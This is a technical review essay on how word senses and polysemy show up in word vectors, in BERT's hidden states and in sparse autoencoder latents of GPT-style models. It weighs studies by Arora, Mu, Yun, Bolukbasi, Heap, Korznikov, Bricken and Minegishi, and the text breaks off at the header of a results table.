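Arora and colleagues expect mistakes in the last atom or two, and some occurred here as well. The opera atom for "tie" has no evident connection with any sense of the word. The climate atom for "spring" is a milder case, since it fits the season but adds little to the atoms for dates and flowers.

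The rows also match dictionary senses less neatly than the equation suggests. Two of the atoms for "tie" cover the same sense, the drawn match. None clearly covers the act of fastening, although the wiring atom may reflect it in part. The learned dictionary has an atom for hand actions, close to "pulling", "twisting" and "grabbing", but it isn't among the five for "tie". The match is worse for "bank", which appears in an appendix to the earlier version. One of its atoms covers financial institutions and another covers rivers, but the other three are near "believe" and "understand", near "masjid" and "bazar", and near "occult" and "freemasonry".

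The same appendix includes a measure of the atoms' stability, which the published paper leaves out. Around two thirds of the atoms in one run had a counterpart in the other runs with a dot product above 0.85, close enough that their ten nearest words were mostly the same. Most atoms therefore did not depend on the starting point, although an atom that recurs in every run can still be the wrong sense for "tie".

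### Merging words in bulk

Testing the sum directly requires words whose senses are known, such as artificial words, where the experimenter decides which occurrences belong to which "sense". The published paper repeats the merging experiment with many pairs at once and compares the trained vectors with those that Theorem 2 predicts. The average cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors was about 0.9 with 10 merged pairs, and between 0.75 and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which cover most of the vocabulary.

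The squared cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the predicted direction. It is about 81 percent for 10 pairs and between 56 and 59 percent for 30,000. The prediction for 30,000 pairs is still far better than chance, but it leaves more than two fifths of the squared length unexplained. Real vocabulary is closer to this larger experiment, because most frequent words have several senses.

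Mu and colleagues ran a similar test but judged the linear hypothesis more harshly, calling it "fragile". They varied the number of artificial words from 1 to 5,000 and merged two to five words into each. The fit worsened fairly quickly as the number of artificial words grew. They attributed this to the proof in the earlier version, which assumes that any other word occurs near at most one of the merged words. That assumption is plausible for a single pair of unrelated words but fails when thousands of words change at once.

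Theorem 2 does not need that assumption, because it averages over windows and holds whether or not the two senses share neighbours. But its thought experiment keeps the other words' vectors fixed, and in a corpus with 30,000 mergers nearly all the neighbours have changed too. Mu and colleagues kept the other vectors fixed and still saw the fit decline, so changes in the neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. They trained each configuration only once, so chance may have affected their results. In all the studies, the sum gets less accurate as more of the vocabulary becomes ambiguous, but the results differ on how much accuracy remains.

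Arora and colleagues also tested real words. They built vectors for a word's senses from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and measured the angle between the word's vector and the space of all weighted sums of its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on how the word vectors had been trained, whereas a random vector in 300 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.13 with a space spanned by five others. This rules out chance, but the test is lenient because it allows any weights, including negative ones, so it does not examine the prediction about relative frequencies. WordNet's related words for a sense would also tend to resemble the word itself even if the word's vector were not a weighted sum of its sense vectors.

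### Contexts as subspaces

Mu and colleagues proposed a different geometry, in which a word's senses appear in the contexts around it. They took the vectors of about ten content words on each side of a target word and found that four dimensions nearly always captured at least half of the variation among the roughly 21 context words. For random words, four dimensions would capture about 20 percent. They therefore represented each context by a low-dimensional subspace, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.

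A word with one meaning should then lie near where all its context subspaces meet. Across the 14,829 contexts of "typhoon" in their Wikipedia corpus, the average cosine between the word's vector and a context subspace was 0.693, compared with 0.305 for randomly chosen contexts. For an ambiguous word such as "crane", the contexts about machines should meet along one direction and the contexts about birds along another. Their algorithm, K-Grassmeans, finds these directions much like ordinary clustering, by alternately assigning each context to the nearest direction and moving each direction as close as possible to its assigned contexts.

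The method works on one word at a time, so it can find distinctions for which no shared atom exists. Mu and colleagues report that it separated the senses of "air" in "on the air", "the air force" and air that carries a smell. But it needs the original text, while sparse coding needs only the finished vectors. Its directions also make poor sense vectors because they are too alike. Two random directions had an average cosine of 0.889, far higher than that of two random word vectors. Mu and colleagues got usable sense vectors by labelling the corpus with their algorithm and training word2vec again, which is close to carrying out the thought experiment by machine.

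Mu and colleagues presented this work at a conference in 2017, and the published version of Arora and colleagues' paper compares the two methods on SemEval-2010, a shared test of sense induction. A program must sort passages containing a given word into groups by sense, without being told the senses. The test covers 50 nouns and 50 verbs in 8,915 passages. Two scores, both out of 100, measure agreement with human labels. The V-measure tends to reward many groups, and the paired F-score rewards few. Mu and colleagues' method had a V-measure of 7.3 and an F-score of 57.1 with two groups per word, and 14.5 and 44.1 with five. In Arora and colleagues' table, their own method has a slightly higher F-score and a lower V-measure for the same number of groups, but the accompanying sentence states the reverse.

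V-measures this low mean that neither method comes close to reproducing the labelled senses. The labels may be part of the problem. Mu and colleagues complain that the test splits "guarantee" into four meanings, where they see only one, a formal promise. On a coarser set of senses they compiled themselves, their V-measure with five groups rose to 34.4.

### Similarity ratings and the police lineup

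Another standard test measures how well a method judges the similarity of two words when each appears in a sentence. Ten people rated each of the test's 2,003 word pairs. Arora and colleagues' method reached a rank correlation of 0.652 with the human ratings, against 0.657 for the best method in their comparison. Mu and colleagues' table lists a higher score, 0.679, for a rival model with several vectors per word.

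The test is a weak measure of how well a model handles polysemy. Plain word2vec, which ignores the sentences, scored 0.622. Mu and colleagues therefore picked out the 241 pairs in which the same word form appears in two different sentences. Their best correlation on these pairs was 0.274, compared with 0.213 for the rival model. Most of the agreement on the full test evidently comes from pairs where one vector per word is good enough.

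Arora and colleagues designed a test, the police lineup, to measure whether a method can tell a word's true senses from false ones. It has 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. Each sense is described by eight related words, such as "handle", "cutting", "wood" and "chop" for "axes" as tools. The program is given a word and a lineup that mixes its senses with those of other words, and must pick out the true ones. Arora and colleagues also gave the test to graduate students in science and engineering, including non-native speakers with 7 to 10 years of English.

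About 65 percent of the method's choices were correct (its precision), and it found about 75 percent of the true senses (its recall). The non-native speakers had similar scores. Choosing at random from a lineup of 20 candidates would give a precision of about 18 percent.

The result supports the claim that word vectors contain several senses, but it does not show that sparse coding is needed to find them. Mu and colleagues built a baseline from plain word2vec vectors, without atoms, that did as well as Arora and colleagues' method. One reason they give is that Arora and colleagues score a candidate sense partly by its similarity to the word's own vector, so the two procedures overlap. Mu and colleagues' own sense vectors did slightly better than both. All the methods handled the obvious cases and failed on mostly the same difficult ones, such as "bat" in the sense of fluttering one's eyelashes,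 which is rare in Wikipedia.

The baseline does so well partly because the word vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors. In the 60/40 example, the combined vector has a cosine of 0.83 with the garment sense and 0.55 with the match sense, so comparing each candidate with the whole vector will find both. Mu and colleagues use the same linear equation to explain how plain word2vec performs on similarity ratings, although they call the equation fragile elsewhere in the paper.

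### Topics, dictionary senses and grammar

The atoms represent topics, which divide up a language differently from dictionary senses. WordNet lists 26,896 ambiguous English words with an average of 4.77 senses each, or about 128,000 in total, so each of the roughly 2,000 atoms would have to cover more than 60 senses on average. Senses that occur in the same kind of text will usually share an atom.

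Elsewhere, the atoms separate senses more finely than a dictionary does. Arora and colleagues accept that if neighbouring words define a sense, then "paint" has different senses in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural", because "wall" and "mural" appear near different words. They also found a use of "ring" that WordNet lacked, the algebraic structure in mathematics. An atom can therefore correctly describe how people use a word without matching any listed sense. Only a person who looks at the words can tell such a use from a mistake like opera for "tie".

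Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018) objected in *xSense* that discourse atoms are not directly explainable, since a reader has to guess their meaning from words with nearby vectors. They trained a sparse autoencoder on word2vec vectors. For a word in a sentence, their system takes the autoencoder's five most active units, weights them by how well they fit the sentence, and passes the combined "sense vector" to a network that writes a definition.

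For words seen in training but used in new sentences, the network scored 14.8 with the sense vector alone on BLEU, which measures overlap with the dictionary's wording. Also starting the network from the word's full vector raised the score to 33.6, and adding information from the sentence raised it to 40.0. For words absent from training, the three versions scored 12.1, 11.9 and 12.4. The full vector probably helped the network reproduce definitions of that word from its training data. The training data had no definitions of the new words, and no version had a clear advantage on them, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a few sparse units specify a dictionary sense.

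The theory does not model grammar. It treats the words in a window as independent given the discourse, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same probability. It distinguishes nouns from verbs only by the topics they go with. Any effect grammar has on co-occurrence can enter the vectors only as a mismatch between the model and the text, which is how Arora and colleagues explain the roughly 100 atoms they discarded.

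The appendix to the earlier version describes a larger and more varied removal, which cut the number of atoms from 2,376 to 2,095. It removed the 25 atoms that appeared in the codes of the most words, treating such wide use as a sign of systematic bias in the vectors or the corpus. Other removed atoms grouped the user names of Wikipedia editors, or the surnames of people called Albert. Those atoms have nothing to do with grammar, so grammar explains only some of the removals. The rule against widely used atoms is more troubling for anyone interested in syntax, because an atom for the past tense or for plural nouns would be useful for thousands of words, so the rule would tend to remove it.

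The atoms still capture some grammar. The nine words closest to the atom for hand actions, from "slapping" to "grabbing", all end in "-ing", so the atom combines a subject with an inflection. When Arora and colleagues looked for example sentences, they also looked up a word's inflected forms separately, which raised the number of atoms for a word from five to between 10 and 20. They note in the earlier version that the method works better for nouns than for other parts of speech. That fits a theory of topics, since nouns name what a text is about, while many verbs, such as "tie" in the sense of fastening, can appear in texts on almost any subject.

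## One dictionary for all of BERT's layers, and how its factors were read

Discourse atoms come from vectors that stay the same in every sentence, so they cannot show how a model determines which sense of "tie" is meant in a particular sentence. Yun and colleagues looked for this in BERT's hidden states. The usual method at the time was probing, which involves training a small classifier on the hidden states to predict a label such as part of speech. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden states contain the distinction, but researchers can only test for distinctions they have already thought of. Yun and colleagues also objected that probing makes it hard to tell where in the network a piece of information arises.

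### Why one dictionary for every layer

Yun and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged. They treated hidden states from different layers, such as layers 2 and 10, as separate examples but reconstructed them all from one shared dictionary of atoms.

Their reason for sharing it was the skip connections, through which each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Leaving aside a normalisation step that BERT applies after each addition, the hidden state at layer $l$ is

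$$x^{(l)}=x^{(0)}+\Delta^{(1)}+\Delta^{(2)}+\dots+\Delta^{(l)}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the input vector and each $\Delta$ is one layer's contribution. Yun and colleagues reasoned that a hidden state should therefore be a superposition of what all the lower layers put there, and that an atom useful at layer 2 should still be useful at layer 10. A shared dictionary also makes layers comparable. With a separate dictionary for each layer, someone would have to work out which atom of layer 10 corresponds to which atom of layer 2.

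### Top-activating examples and importance curves

For each factor at each layer, Yun and colleagues collected the 1,000 hidden states with the largest coefficients on that factor, each from a different passage. They printed a few of these passages with the corresponding word marked, and looked for something the passages had in common. Each layer has its own list, so a reader can compare a factor's top passages at layers 0, 2 and 4.

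The same 1,000 coefficients give the importance score of factor $c$ at layer $l$, which is simply their mean:

$$I_c^{(l)}=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{x\in X_c^{(l)}}\alpha_c(x)$$

Here $X_c^{(l)}$ is the set of top hidden states at that layer. The scores form fairly smooth curves when plotted across the layers. Some peak in the early layers and decline slowly, while others rise slowly and peak late. Yun and colleagues plotted the same curves for single coordinates of the hidden states and saw no particular pattern.

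Yun and colleagues called a factor low-level if its curve peaked early, and found that such factors usually stood for one meaning of a word. Most factors that peaked after layer 6 were either mid-level, representing phrase or sentence patterns, or high-level, representing long-range patterns. In an appendix, they claim that the position of the peak is enough to assign all three levels. But in the main text they concede that mid-level and high-level curves look alike, and that they had to separate the two kinds of factor by hand after examining the top examples.

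The label "high-level" therefore reflects a person's judgement about how much text a pattern covers. The curves support a difference between word meanings and everything else, but they give no evidence that BERT detects long-range patterns later than phrases. credwood thought it was worth developing an automatic rule for the distinction, and suggested fitting extra dictionaries halfway through each layer, after the attention step that brings in information from other tokens.

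### Saliency by masking words

To make the hand sorting easier, Yun and colleagues used LIME, a general method for explaining the output of any function by disturbing its input. They started from a passage in which some token had a large coefficient on the factor. They made many copies of the passage, replaced random tokens in each with the marker for an unknown word, and ran every copy through BERT and the sparse coding solver to get a new coefficient. Then they fitted a linear model that predicts the coefficient from which tokens remain. In the usual form of such a regression, the weights $w$ minimise

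$$\sum_i \pi_i\big(f(s_i)-h_i\cdot w\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

where $f(s_i)$ is the coefficient for copy $s_i$, and $h_i$ has a 1 for each token left in place and a 0 for each masked one. The factor $\pi_i$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. Yun and colleagues based it on the cosine between $h_i$ and a list of all ones, which equals the square root of the share of tokens kept, so a copy with a quarter of its tokens left has a similarity of 0.5. The last term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. After a first run they kept only the positions with the largest weights and repeated the procedure on those.

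In the resulting saliency map, strong red marks a token whose masking would lower the coefficient a lot. Green marks a negative weight, meaning that masking the token raises the coefficient. Yun and colleagues found negative weights hard to interpret.

A linear model can also hide how tokens work together. Suppose a coefficient is 1 when two words are both present and 0 otherwise. If each word is masked half the time, and the penalty and similarity weights are ignored, the best fit gives each word a weight of 1/3. A different factor that adds 1/2 for either word would give each a weight of 1/2. Both maps colour the same two words red, so the map locates the words that matter without showing whether the factor requires both. This is a limitation for patterns such as repetition, which depend on both copies of a phrase being present.

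### Do factors persist through the layers?

Yun and colleagues concluded from the smooth curves that a strong feature learned in BERT's early layers persists to the final layer, with its weight gradually decaying as other features join it.

The addition and normalisation in BERT make such a decline plausible. In a hypothetical example, each layer adds a component half as long as the current vector and at right angles to it, then shrinks the result to the original length. Each layer therefore multiplies the old content by about 0.89, which leaves 57 percent after five layers and 33 percent after ten, although no layer has removed anything.

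The importance score cannot confirm that this happens, because Yun and colleagues chose the 1,000 hidden states separately at each layer. Suppose a factor has a coefficient of 10 at layer 2 for one group of words, a coefficient of 9 at layer 4 for a different group, and is zero otherwise. Its score falls only from 10 to 9, even though no word keeps the factor from one layer to the next. A factor can also pick out different things at different layers. For one factor, 95.5 percent of the top 200 examples at layer 10 were unit conversions, but none of the top examples at layers 4 and 6 were.

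Testing persistence means following individual tokens through the layers, and credwood's version of the BERT code could have been a start on this for GPT-style models. It works with TransformerLens, a software library for studying such models, and can fit dictionaries after each attention step. But credwood lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for any GPT-style model, so the undated post has no findings, only a description of the adapted code and ideas for later work. The post leaves open whether random masking suits GPT-style models. Masking a token in these models cannot affect the hidden states to its left, so a saliency map for a word could highlight only that word and earlier ones.

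Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, carried out nearly the same test with sparse autoencoders. For each model, most of them from the Pythia family, they trained one autoencoder on the hidden states from every layer. They cited Yun and colleagues as an exception to the usual practice of treating layers separately. They had first tried joining a token's vectors from all layers into one long vector, but that produces a single code for all the layers, so it can't show how activations change from one layer to the next. The shared dictionary rebuilt hidden states about as well as separate ones did, leaving 8 to 11 percent of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, which supports Yun and colleagues' choice of design.

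Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some token and stay active in later layers. To check, they treated each latent's activations across layers as shares of a total:

$$P(\text{layer}=\ell\mid \text{token }t,\text{ latent }j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'}h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. They then computed the variance of the layer number, once for each latent over all its tokens and once for each token separately. For a latent that is active only at layer 3 for half its tokens and only at layer 9 for the other half, the first variance is 9 and the second is 0. If every token activated it equally at layers 3 and 9, both would be 9.

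Over 10 million tokens, the results were close to the first case. The average variance for one latent was 54 to 88 percent of the variance over all latents, so latents were active at many layers. Within a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 percent of the latent's overall variance, so most latents were active at one layer for any given token, but that layer differed between tokens.

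Lawson and colleagues did not compute importance scores, but latents spread over many layers in this way could easily produce smooth curves like BERT's. The explanation that Yun and colleagues gave for the curves fits these findings less well, because in these GPT-style models a latent that is active for a word at one layer is usually inactive for the same word at most others.

Part of this might come from the TopK rule, which kept the 32 largest activations. A latent that fades gradually drops to exactly zero once 32 others exceed it, even if some of its direction remains in the hidden state. The same information might also point in different directions at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which uses learned transformations to map each layer's hidden states towards the form they take in the last layer. Activations within a single token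 then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern stayed similar. Neither study followed single tokens through BERT, so whether a factor persists across its layers within one token is still a guess.

### Patterns in arbitrary directions

Every label in the BERT study depends on someone reading top-activating examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be badly misleading. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering set based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. They represented each sentence as a vector, using BERT's final hidden state at the marker that opens every input. They then examined single coordinates of this vector, which they call neurons.

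For coordinate 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from the question-answering passages opened with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, people pulled documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have found a clear label for the coordinate, but that label would not have fit the other two lists.

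To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top-activating or random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

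Across the four collections, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Random directions were as likely as coordinates to yield a pattern, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

Their main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same neighbourhood. They therefore resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest neighbourhood changes with the collection. Annotators added some patterns of their own. The most generous found 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

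Some directions did keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 words common in all four collections and checked whether each word's frequency rose or fell steadily along each coordinate. In about 1.6 percent of the word-coordinate pairs, the frequency rose in all four collections or fell in all four. That share is small, but independent random orderings would almost never produce such agreement.

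This is an indirect test of Yun and colleagues' factors, because it used one vector per sentence from the last layer and examined coordinates and random directions, which no algorithm had chosen to explain the data sparsely. It does conflict with their argument that factors are preferable because single coordinates lack meaning, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found a pattern for 80 percent of the coordinates they tried. However, the two groups looked at different hidden states, and a pattern in the annotation study had to fit at least three of the ten sentences, which is a low bar. Without blind annotation of factors and coordinates side by side, nobody can say how much more interpretable the factors are.

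Most of Yun and colleagues' examples read like Wikipedia articles about warships, hurricanes, albums and football seasons. A factor labelled from such text might look different in novels. Their test of "left" on the Brown corpus is an exception, because it tried the factor on text that other people had collected and labelled.

### Random networks and random atoms

A stricter test is to check whether the method would also find interpretable atoms in a model that had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained input vectors and randomised the rest, and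 a third used the model from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector.

They scored 100 latents per autoencoder automatically. A language model read each latent's examples and wrote an explanation, then used that explanation to judge whether tokens marked in passages were marked correctly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance.

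One explanation they offer needs only a line of algebra. If the input vectors are sparse sums, $x=\Phi\alpha$, then multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(W\Phi)\,\alpha$$

which has the same sparse code with a different dictionary. A layer of random weights can thus preserve whatever structure the words already had. Heap and colleagues also present toy experiments in which random networks make their inputs look sparser than before, and leave open which effect matters more.

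The scores did not reflect a difference that Heap and colleagues found when they measured how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew in later layers, but in the randomised ones it stayed low, with latents active on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training, and they discuss studies that did find differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random one-layer transformers by their interpretability scores, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues saw in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found far more structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts in chess need not be rare, whereas in language they mostly are.

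For BERT, this makes the word-level factors the most doubtful. A factor whose top examples all contain "mind" might only identify the word, and a randomised BERT could plausibly produce a similar one. It would be less likely to produce a factor that separates two uses of the same word, or one that covers runs of many different adjectives.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and kept the language model intact. Using an autoencoder on Google's Gemma 2 2B, they fixed either the atoms or the encoder weights at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each atom move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training.

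That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves up to 36 percent of an atom's squared length free to be learned, and the encoder, which decides where a latent is active, trains without restriction. The version with a random encoder is more relevant to top-activating examples, because its activation patterns are random from the start. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

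They also tested the autoencoders on 100-dimensional vectors generated from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct its data fairly well and still miss most of the directions that generated it. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

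*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early study of Pythia-70M, found that atoms from dictionary learning had higher automatic interpretability scores than every baseline tested. This held for hidden states and neuron outputs, and also when the researchers compared only the directions. This is evidence for dictionary learning in a small GPT-style model, but it cannot replace the missing comparison in BERT.

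### What the BERT study left untested

Yun and colleagues did not use a random control. They did not fit a dictionary to a BERT with random weights, or mix the top examples of random directions in with those of their factors. Their only comparison of this kind was with single coordinates.

They also give almost no recall figures. For ten phrase-level factors, they report what share of the top 200 examples matched the label, often 100 percent. This measures how reliable a factor is where its coefficient is largest, but not how many instances of the pattern it misses. If a corpus contained 50,000 lists of nouns and a factor was active on 500 of them, its top 200 examples could all be correct while it missed 99 percent of the lists. The exception is again "left", where they test a factor on labelled occurrences and report both precision and recall.

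Finally, they never intervened on the model. Masking words and writing test sentences can show what a factor responds to, but not whether BERT uses it. To test that, someone would have to change the factor's coefficient, put the rebuilt hidden state back and check whether the predictions change as expected. Even that test needs a control. Korznikov and colleagues edited latents to make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French. An autoencoder whose atoms were kept near random directions scored 0.73 on such edits, and the fully trained one scored 0.72.

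## Word senses in BERT and in GPT-style models

The best evidence that an atom in BERT can pick out one meaning of a word comes from the word "left". Yun and colleagues labelled factor 30 as the verb "left" in the sense of leaving or exiting, and tested the label on sentences where people had marked every word's part of speech.

### Factor 30 and the verb "left"

At layer 0, the factor's top examples mix several uses of "left". In one, a man "left his family" in Italy, while others contain "left wing", "left hand" and "left halfback". At layer 2, two of the five printed examples describe a departure, one of them about fossils that "had left china illegally". The other three are "what was left of this tropical depression", prisoners "left to starve" and the name "Lefty". At layer 4, all five examples describe someone or something leaving, including a mob, federal troops and a soul departing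 from the body. This last list is labelled layer 6 in the figure, but layer 4 in the caption and the appendix.

The uses were bound to be mixed at layer 0, because the vectors there contain nothing from the surrounding words. Their separation by layer 4 is the informative result.

To measure the separation, Yun and colleagues collected the sentences in the Brown corpus that contain "left" and divided them by whether annotators had tagged it as a verb. At layer 0, the average coefficient on factor 30 was the same for both groups. At layer 2 it was higher for the verbs, and at layer 4 the difference had grown so much that a single cutoff almost separated the groups. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns the coefficient $a$ into a probability:

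$$\Pr[\text{verb}\mid a]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ua+v)}}$$

With only one input, this means choosing a cutoff and calling every "left" above it a verb. Yun and colleagues compared the result with two part-of-speech taggers, one of them a BERT model trained further for tagging. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
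| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Logistic regression on factor 30, layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Yun and colleagues found it fascinating that one factor could beat classifiers trained on labelled data. Their regression also used labels, but only to fit two numbers, $u$ and $v$, which leaves little room for overfitting. The result is impressive because they found the direction itself without labels.

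The comparison with the taggers means less. A tagger assigns one of many classes to every word in a sentence, whereas the regression makes a yes-or-no classification of one word. Its lead over BERT is 0.2 points, and the paper does not report how many sentences were used. If the corpus had 300 verbal uses of "left", the 0.6-point difference in recall would be about two sentences.

Yun and colleagues omit two comparisons that would have been more useful. A regression on the best single coordinate of the hidden state would show whether the atom separates the uses better than an ordinary axis does, and a regression on all 768 coordinates would show how much of BERT's information about "left" the atom captures.

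The labels are also parts of speech, which match the senses of "left" only roughly. "Left" is usually an adjective or a noun when it means the direction and a verb when it means departing, but the verb has other senses too. Three of the 15 top examples that the appendix prints for factor 30 at layer 4 do not describe a departure: a man "left everything to his son", a government "left thousands unemployed", and a story had been "left unfinished". A part-of-speech test would count all three as correct, but they contradict Yun and colleagues' statement that the top 1,000 examples contain only the sense of exiting. The factor evidently responds to "left" as a form of "leave", whichever sense is meant.

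### "Park", "light" and "mind"

Yun and colleagues present three other word-level factors alongside factor 30 and say that all the top-activated words have a single sense. The 15 examples per factor in their appendix support this for some factors and contradict it for others.

The paper describes factor 16 as "park" used as a person's first or last name. Only six of the 15 examples refer to a person called Park. Three are about the band Linkin Park, and the others include "theme park", "central park zoo", the football ground Boundary Park and an ordinary park with "legendary caves". The BERT model's input was lowercase, so it had no capital letters to distinguish names from other uses. A factor for the word "park", regardless of meaning, would produce much the same list.

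Factor 33 is supposed to represent the noun "light" in the sense of visible light. Six examples clearly fit, including "laser light" and "fading light". Three others are figurative, including one about pirates portrayed "in a sympathetic light", and two come from the name of a toy company, Early Light. The word isn't a noun in "light-brown" or "light-industrial", and "light-brown" is among the three examples that Yun and colleagues chose for the main text. Another passage mentions "light horsemen", but it also contains "moon light", so the factor may have responded to that literal use instead.

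The factor for "mind" fits its label better. Fourteen of its 15 examples contain the noun, and the other contains "a memory in your head", which suggests that the factor extends to a near-synonym. But this is an easy case, because the noun has few competing meanings. Checking whether the factor stays inactive for the verb, as in "do you mind", would require a test like the one Yun and colleagues ran for "left".

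Factor 47, which appears only in the appendix, covers plants in general. Its examples include "tree", "trees" and "plant", and one passage is about the falling apple in the story about gravity. None of the 15 examples uses "plant" to mean a factory. The factor therefore seems to select one meaning of "plant" and also to cover other words with related meanings, much like a discourse atom in static vectors.

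The factors for "park" and "light" are weak evidence that BERT had learned to separate senses, because Heap and colleagues found latents tied to one or a few tokens in randomised networks too.

Gábor Berend's *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020) applied dictionary learning to contextual vectors and used the resulting sparse codes for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which sense a word has in a given sentence. The sparse codes improved on the original dense vectors for English. This tests word senses more directly than a part-of-speech test does, because the labels are senses. But the method combines information from many atoms, and the complete code can distinguish senses that a single atom mixes, so its success does not require any one atom to match a sense.

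### The same word in different contexts

In a GPT-style model, Bricken and colleagues found many "token-in-context" features, latents that respond to a particular token in a particular kind of text. One latent in their smallest dictionary (512 atoms) is most active on "the" in mathematical prose and raises the model's probability for next words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". It is also active on other words that noun phrases can follow, such as "special" and "this".

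In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, Bricken and colleagues found more specific versions of this latent. One responds to "the" in writing about machine learning and makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely as the next word. Another responds to "the" in abstract algebra and topology and makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. A third does the same for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" in writing about gravitation and field theory.

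"The" has the same meaning in all these texts. The latents divide its occurrences by which nouns are likely to follow, because a model trained to predict the next token needs that information. Different senses of an ambiguous word can have separate latents for the same reason, since they are often followed by different words. But two uses that a dictionary would list under one sense can also have separate latents if they are followed by different words.

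Dictionary size also affects how finely latents divide a token's uses. Bricken and colleagues' tokenizer splits some words after their first letter, so "pattern" can begin with the token "P". In a small dictionary, they found latents that seemed to be active on every occurrence of one token, such as "P", and on nothing else. This puzzled them at first, because the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. Larger dictionaries had many latents for "P" instead of one, each active in different contexts and raising the probability of different next tokens. They concluded that the model has many similar directions for "P", which a small dictionary has to merge into one.

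They call this feature splitting, although some latents in a larger dictionary combine parts of several latents from a smaller one, rather than dividing a single latent more finely.

Splitting is a serious problem for the idea that each sense has its own atom. A small dictionary might have one latent for "bank", a larger one separate latents for the financial and river senses, and a still larger one separate latents for central banks and investment banks. For the idea to hold generally, a single dictionary size would have to split every word into exactly its lexicographic senses. The loss function doesn't encourage this, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparse codes.

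Splitting could also explain why factor 16 mixes different kinds of "park". If the BERT dictionary had only the 532 factors in its public viewer, it was about as small as the smallest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained. In that case, BERT may well distinguish "park" as a surname from "park" as a zoo, but the dictionary was too small to give each its own atom.

### A test with pairs of sentences

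Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested directly whether a word activates different latents when its meaning changes. They used sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset, where the two sentences share a word and each pair is labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. They selected 1,112 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings, and included only words that form a single token in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer GPT-style model. One pair for "space", labeled as different in meaning, has astronauts in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. Another, labeled as the same, has the space between the teeth and an open space in the jungle.

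Minegishi and colleagues put each sentence into a fixed template that repeated the target word after the sentence, then encoded the hidden state at the repeated word with a sparse autoencoder. At that position, even a model that uses only the text to the left has the whole sentence as context. In ordinary text, the clues to a word's meaning may come after the word, as in "The bank raised its interest rates", so these scores could overstate how well latents separate senses where a word first occurs.

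The test considers only the latent with the largest activation. This top latent should be the same for both sentences if the word's meaning is the same, and different otherwise. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. Because the two kinds of pair are equally common, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity.

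Minegishi and colleagues applied the test to publicly released autoencoders for three models. The first two rows of the table are reference points. An autoencoder that always had the same top latent would get every same-meaning pair right and every other pair wrong. One whose top latent was random would get nearly every same-meaning pair wrong and nearly every other pair right, because two latents picked at random from 24,576 are almost never the same.

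| Autoencoder | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
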